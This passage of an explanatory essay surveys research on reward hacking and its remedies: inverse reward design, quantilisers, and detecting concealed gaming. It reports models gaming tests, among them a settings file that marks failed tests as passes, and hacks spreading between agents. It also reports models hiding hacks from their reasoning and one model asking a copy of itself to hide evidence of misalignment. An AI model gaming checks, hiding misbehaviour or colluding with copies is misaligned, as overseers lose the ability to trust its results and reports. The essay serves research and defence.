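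The researchers suggest that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misbehaviour that they were meant to break. The approved opinion had become something like a password, which the model could repeat and even defend without it shaping what the model learned next. Documents that created a new link had a more predictable effect. When they described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, models that learned to hack more often did the same when answering moral questions. The study covers one model and one training environment, and the documents were a tiny amount of text compared with the model's original training data.

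Other groups have had less success reproducing the spread itself. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated Anthropic's experiment at AISI with four open models. The models reliably learned to hack when the instructions described the hacks, but they misbehaved elsewhere only inconsistently. The team also trained one small model under each of six instructions about hacking. On two tests, the versions trained with permission to hack misbehaved most, the opposite of Anthropic's result. When a reader asked about this, one of the three agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much.

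In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied programming tasks with loopholes. Both models learned to hack and also hacked in new environments that were built differently. GPT-OSS 120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but neither model showed the extreme misbehaviour that Anthropic had reported. Cheating on one task therefore seems to lead fairly reliably to cheating on others, while the spread to sabotage and deception depends on details that nobody has yet identified.

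Permitting the hacking also does nothing to stop it. All the hacking models in Jose and Stastny's experiment were exploiting nearly every problem by the end of training, and Golechha and colleagues found that models learned to hack soonest when the instructions encouraged it. A developer who uses the technique still needs another way to get honest work.

### When agents copy each other

A hack that stays in the code can also affect other agents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models that learned to game a testing program. One of them added a settings file that reported failed tests as passes. The researchers then gave ten of its programs to other models as examples of a teammate's work on different problems. Claude Opus 4.7 used a trick of this kind in 85% of the programs it wrote, and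 GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. When GPT-5.5 could see its test failures and try again, it eventually used one on about a quarter of the problems where its first attempt had failed.

Hu and colleagues worked out when a small number of hacks will grow as each agent learns from the programs of the one before. The growth factor is

R = kθ/u

where k is the number of example programs each agent sees, θ is the chance that it uses the trick when exactly one of them contains it, and u is its chance of passing the tests when none do. Suppose an agent sees five examples and θ is 5%. If it passes half of its tasks without copying a hack, R is 0.5, and a 2% share of hacked programs falls to about 1% at the next step. If the tasks are so hard that it passes only a tenth of them, R is 2.5 and the share rises to about 5%. Harder work therefore helps a trick to spread, because there are fewer honest programs to dilute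 it. The formula applies only while hacks are rare.

In some of these chains, the hacks also came with increasingly persuasive comments explaining why they were legitimate. The experiment shows that a developer can't judge the harm from a hack by looking only at the model that learned it. But the models that started the chains had not been trained with permission, so we don't know whether permission would make their hacks less likely to spread.

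Hu and colleagues found that asking an agent to check whether its program really solved the problem reduced hacking in every model they tried, though most still delivered some hacks. They also had a separate agent accept or reject each program. These reviewers blocked most hacks, and several let through almost none, but even the strictest rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers also accepted more hacks when they could see that a program had passed its tests, so a review works better if the reviewer doesn't see test results that the agent may have gamed.

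### Treating the reward as a clue

All the agents so far took their reward at face value. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should instead treat the reward it receives as evidence of what its designer wanted. Their method assumes that the designer tried the reward out in some training environment and chose it because it led to good behaviour there. In symbols,

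P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment. The number β represents the designer's skill. A high β means that the designer almost always picks a reward that works well in training.

Their example is a robot that must reach a target across dirt and grass, and later encounters lava that the designer never thought about. Here is a small version with invented numbers. In training, the robot can take six steps along a dirt path or four steps across the grass. Each step costs 1 point, and the designer adds a penalty of 6 for crossing the grass, so the robot takes the path. There are three possibilities for what the designer really wants, each with a starting probability of one third:

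- grass is bad and lava is harmless
- grass is bad and lava costs 100 points
- grass and lava are both harmless

Suppose β is 1 and the designer could either penalise grass or ignore it. If grass is bad, penalising it leads to a true value of −6 and ignoring it leads to −10, so the probability of choosing the penalty is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰), or 98%. If grass is harmless, the penalty still leads to −6 but ignoring grass leads to −4, so the probability is only 12%. After seeing the penalty, the robot should give 47% to each of the first two possibilities and 6% to the third. It has learned a good deal about grass but nothing about lava, because training included no lava.

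The robot has to choose between a four-step route through lava and a ten-step detour on dirt. If it takes its reward literally, the lava route scores −4 and the detour −10, so it drives through the lava. If it accounts for uncertainty about the reward, the lava route has an expected value of about −51, so it takes the detour.

If the robot had started out nearly certain that lava was harmless, choosing the route with the best average score would not have protected it. With a 4% chance that lava carries a penalty of 100, the lava route averages −8, which is still better than the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the method with cautious planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several versions, such as choosing the route whose worst case is least bad. With that rule, the robot avoids the lava however small the chance of a penalty. But it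 would also walk around a harmless red carpet if its designer had never mentioned carpets.

In simple simulated worlds, this approach did substantially better than taking the reward literally. In one test, the robot had two sensors whose readings had always agreed in training. Later, one sensor classified some squares as the target while the other classified them as grass. A robot that took the reward literally went to those squares, while one using the cautious approach went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

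The method needs a lot of information. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the agent has to know the training environment, the rewards its designer might have chosen, and how it would have behaved under each. Working out that behaviour means solving a planning problem for every candidate reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations even in their small worlds.

Inverse reward design protects against situations the designer didn't foresee, but it assumes that the stated reward works in the situations the designer did consider. This central assumption also fails in some of the best-known cases of gaming. OpenAI's boat circled the lagoon in the same environment for which its reward was chosen. An agent that assumed this reward worked there would conclude that its designers wanted it to go in circles.

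### Settling for less than the maximum

A designer who can't improve the reward can still limit how hard an agent pursues it, for example by stopping training early. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed building such a limit into how the agent chooses actions. A quantiliser starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by their probability in the original distribution.

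This makes every action at most 1/q times as likely as before. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the harm that ordinary behaviour would cause, however wrong the score is for some actions.

For example, suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 is an exploit that gets the highest score but has a true value of −200. For every other action, the score equals the true value, and these values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

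| Fraction kept (q) | Average value of the honest actions kept | Chance of the exploit | Expected value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.02 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 0.1% | 1.55 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1% | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 3.40 | 10% | −16.9 |
| Highest score only | none kept | 100% | −200 |

Keeping the top 10% gives the best result of these. But without the exploit, an agent that took the best of 10,000 actions would have got about 3.9, more than twice as much as the quantiliser. Quantilising limits performance in this way whether or not there is an exploit to guard against.

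A quantiliser gives a stronger guarantee than the KL penalty that language-model developers use. In the earlier example of a reward model that wildly overrated one answer in a million, training could make such answers appear once in 100 while barely increasing the KL divergence. A quantiliser with q = 10% could make them appear at most once in 100,000. Best-of-n sampling gives a similar guarantee, because choosing the best of ten answers makes any given answer at most ten times as likely.

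The guarantee is only as good as the distribution of ordinary actions. If one ordinary attempt in ten already games the task, and those attempts score highest, a quantiliser that keeps the top 10% will always game it. A designer also has to choose q without knowing how common or how harmful the exploits are. The limit weakens if the agent applies it separately to each step of a long task. Over ten steps with q at 10%, a harmful plan that needs an unusual choice at every step could become up to ten billion times as likely as under the ordinary distribution. Applying the limit once to whole plans avoids this, but the agent then needs a realistic distribution of complete plans.

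### When the measured rate falls

Developers will usually judge any remedy by how much gaming they detect. Suppose an evaluator finds gaming in 8% of one model's runs and 2% of its successor's. If the evaluator catches 80% of the gaming both times, the true rate has fallen from 10% to 2.5%. But if the new model hides its gaming better and the evaluator catches only 20% of it, the true rate is still 10%.

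METR warned of this possibility in June 2026, after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It had reason to take concealment seriously, because the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had not trained the model against its written reasoning, since doing so would have put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

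Some remedies create more pressure to hide gaming than others. Removing an answer file gives an agent no reason to hide anything, but penalising every hack that a monitor detects favours the hacks it misses. If the monitor can detect only half of an agent's hacks, training could reduce the measured rate of hacking to zero while the other half continued.

Models can also leave hacks out of their reasoning even when nothing has rewarded them for hiding it. Hu and colleagues confirmed hacks by running each program through a stricter test, then compared the results with the models' written reasoning. Two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks, while a Llama and a Gemma model hid or disguised nearly all of theirs, so someone reading only the reasoning would have thought those two models rarely hacked. When the training instructions banned hacking, models learned to hack later and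 did it less, but their reasoning often hid or disguised the hacks.

Golechha and colleagues found tentative evidence that recognising a test also lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour. Telling a misaligned model that it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than asking it to behave well did. They tested only two models and have little confidence in the result.

Evaluators can partly distinguish an agent that games less from one that hides it better by measuring gaming in two ways. One measure relies on the agent's reasoning or reports, and the other relies only on results, such as those from a stricter test or a task that no honest program can pass. If both rates fall, the agent is probably gaming less, but if only the first falls, it has probably become better at hiding. The second measure can also mislead, because an agent that recognises an impossible task can fail it and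 still cheat on other tasks.
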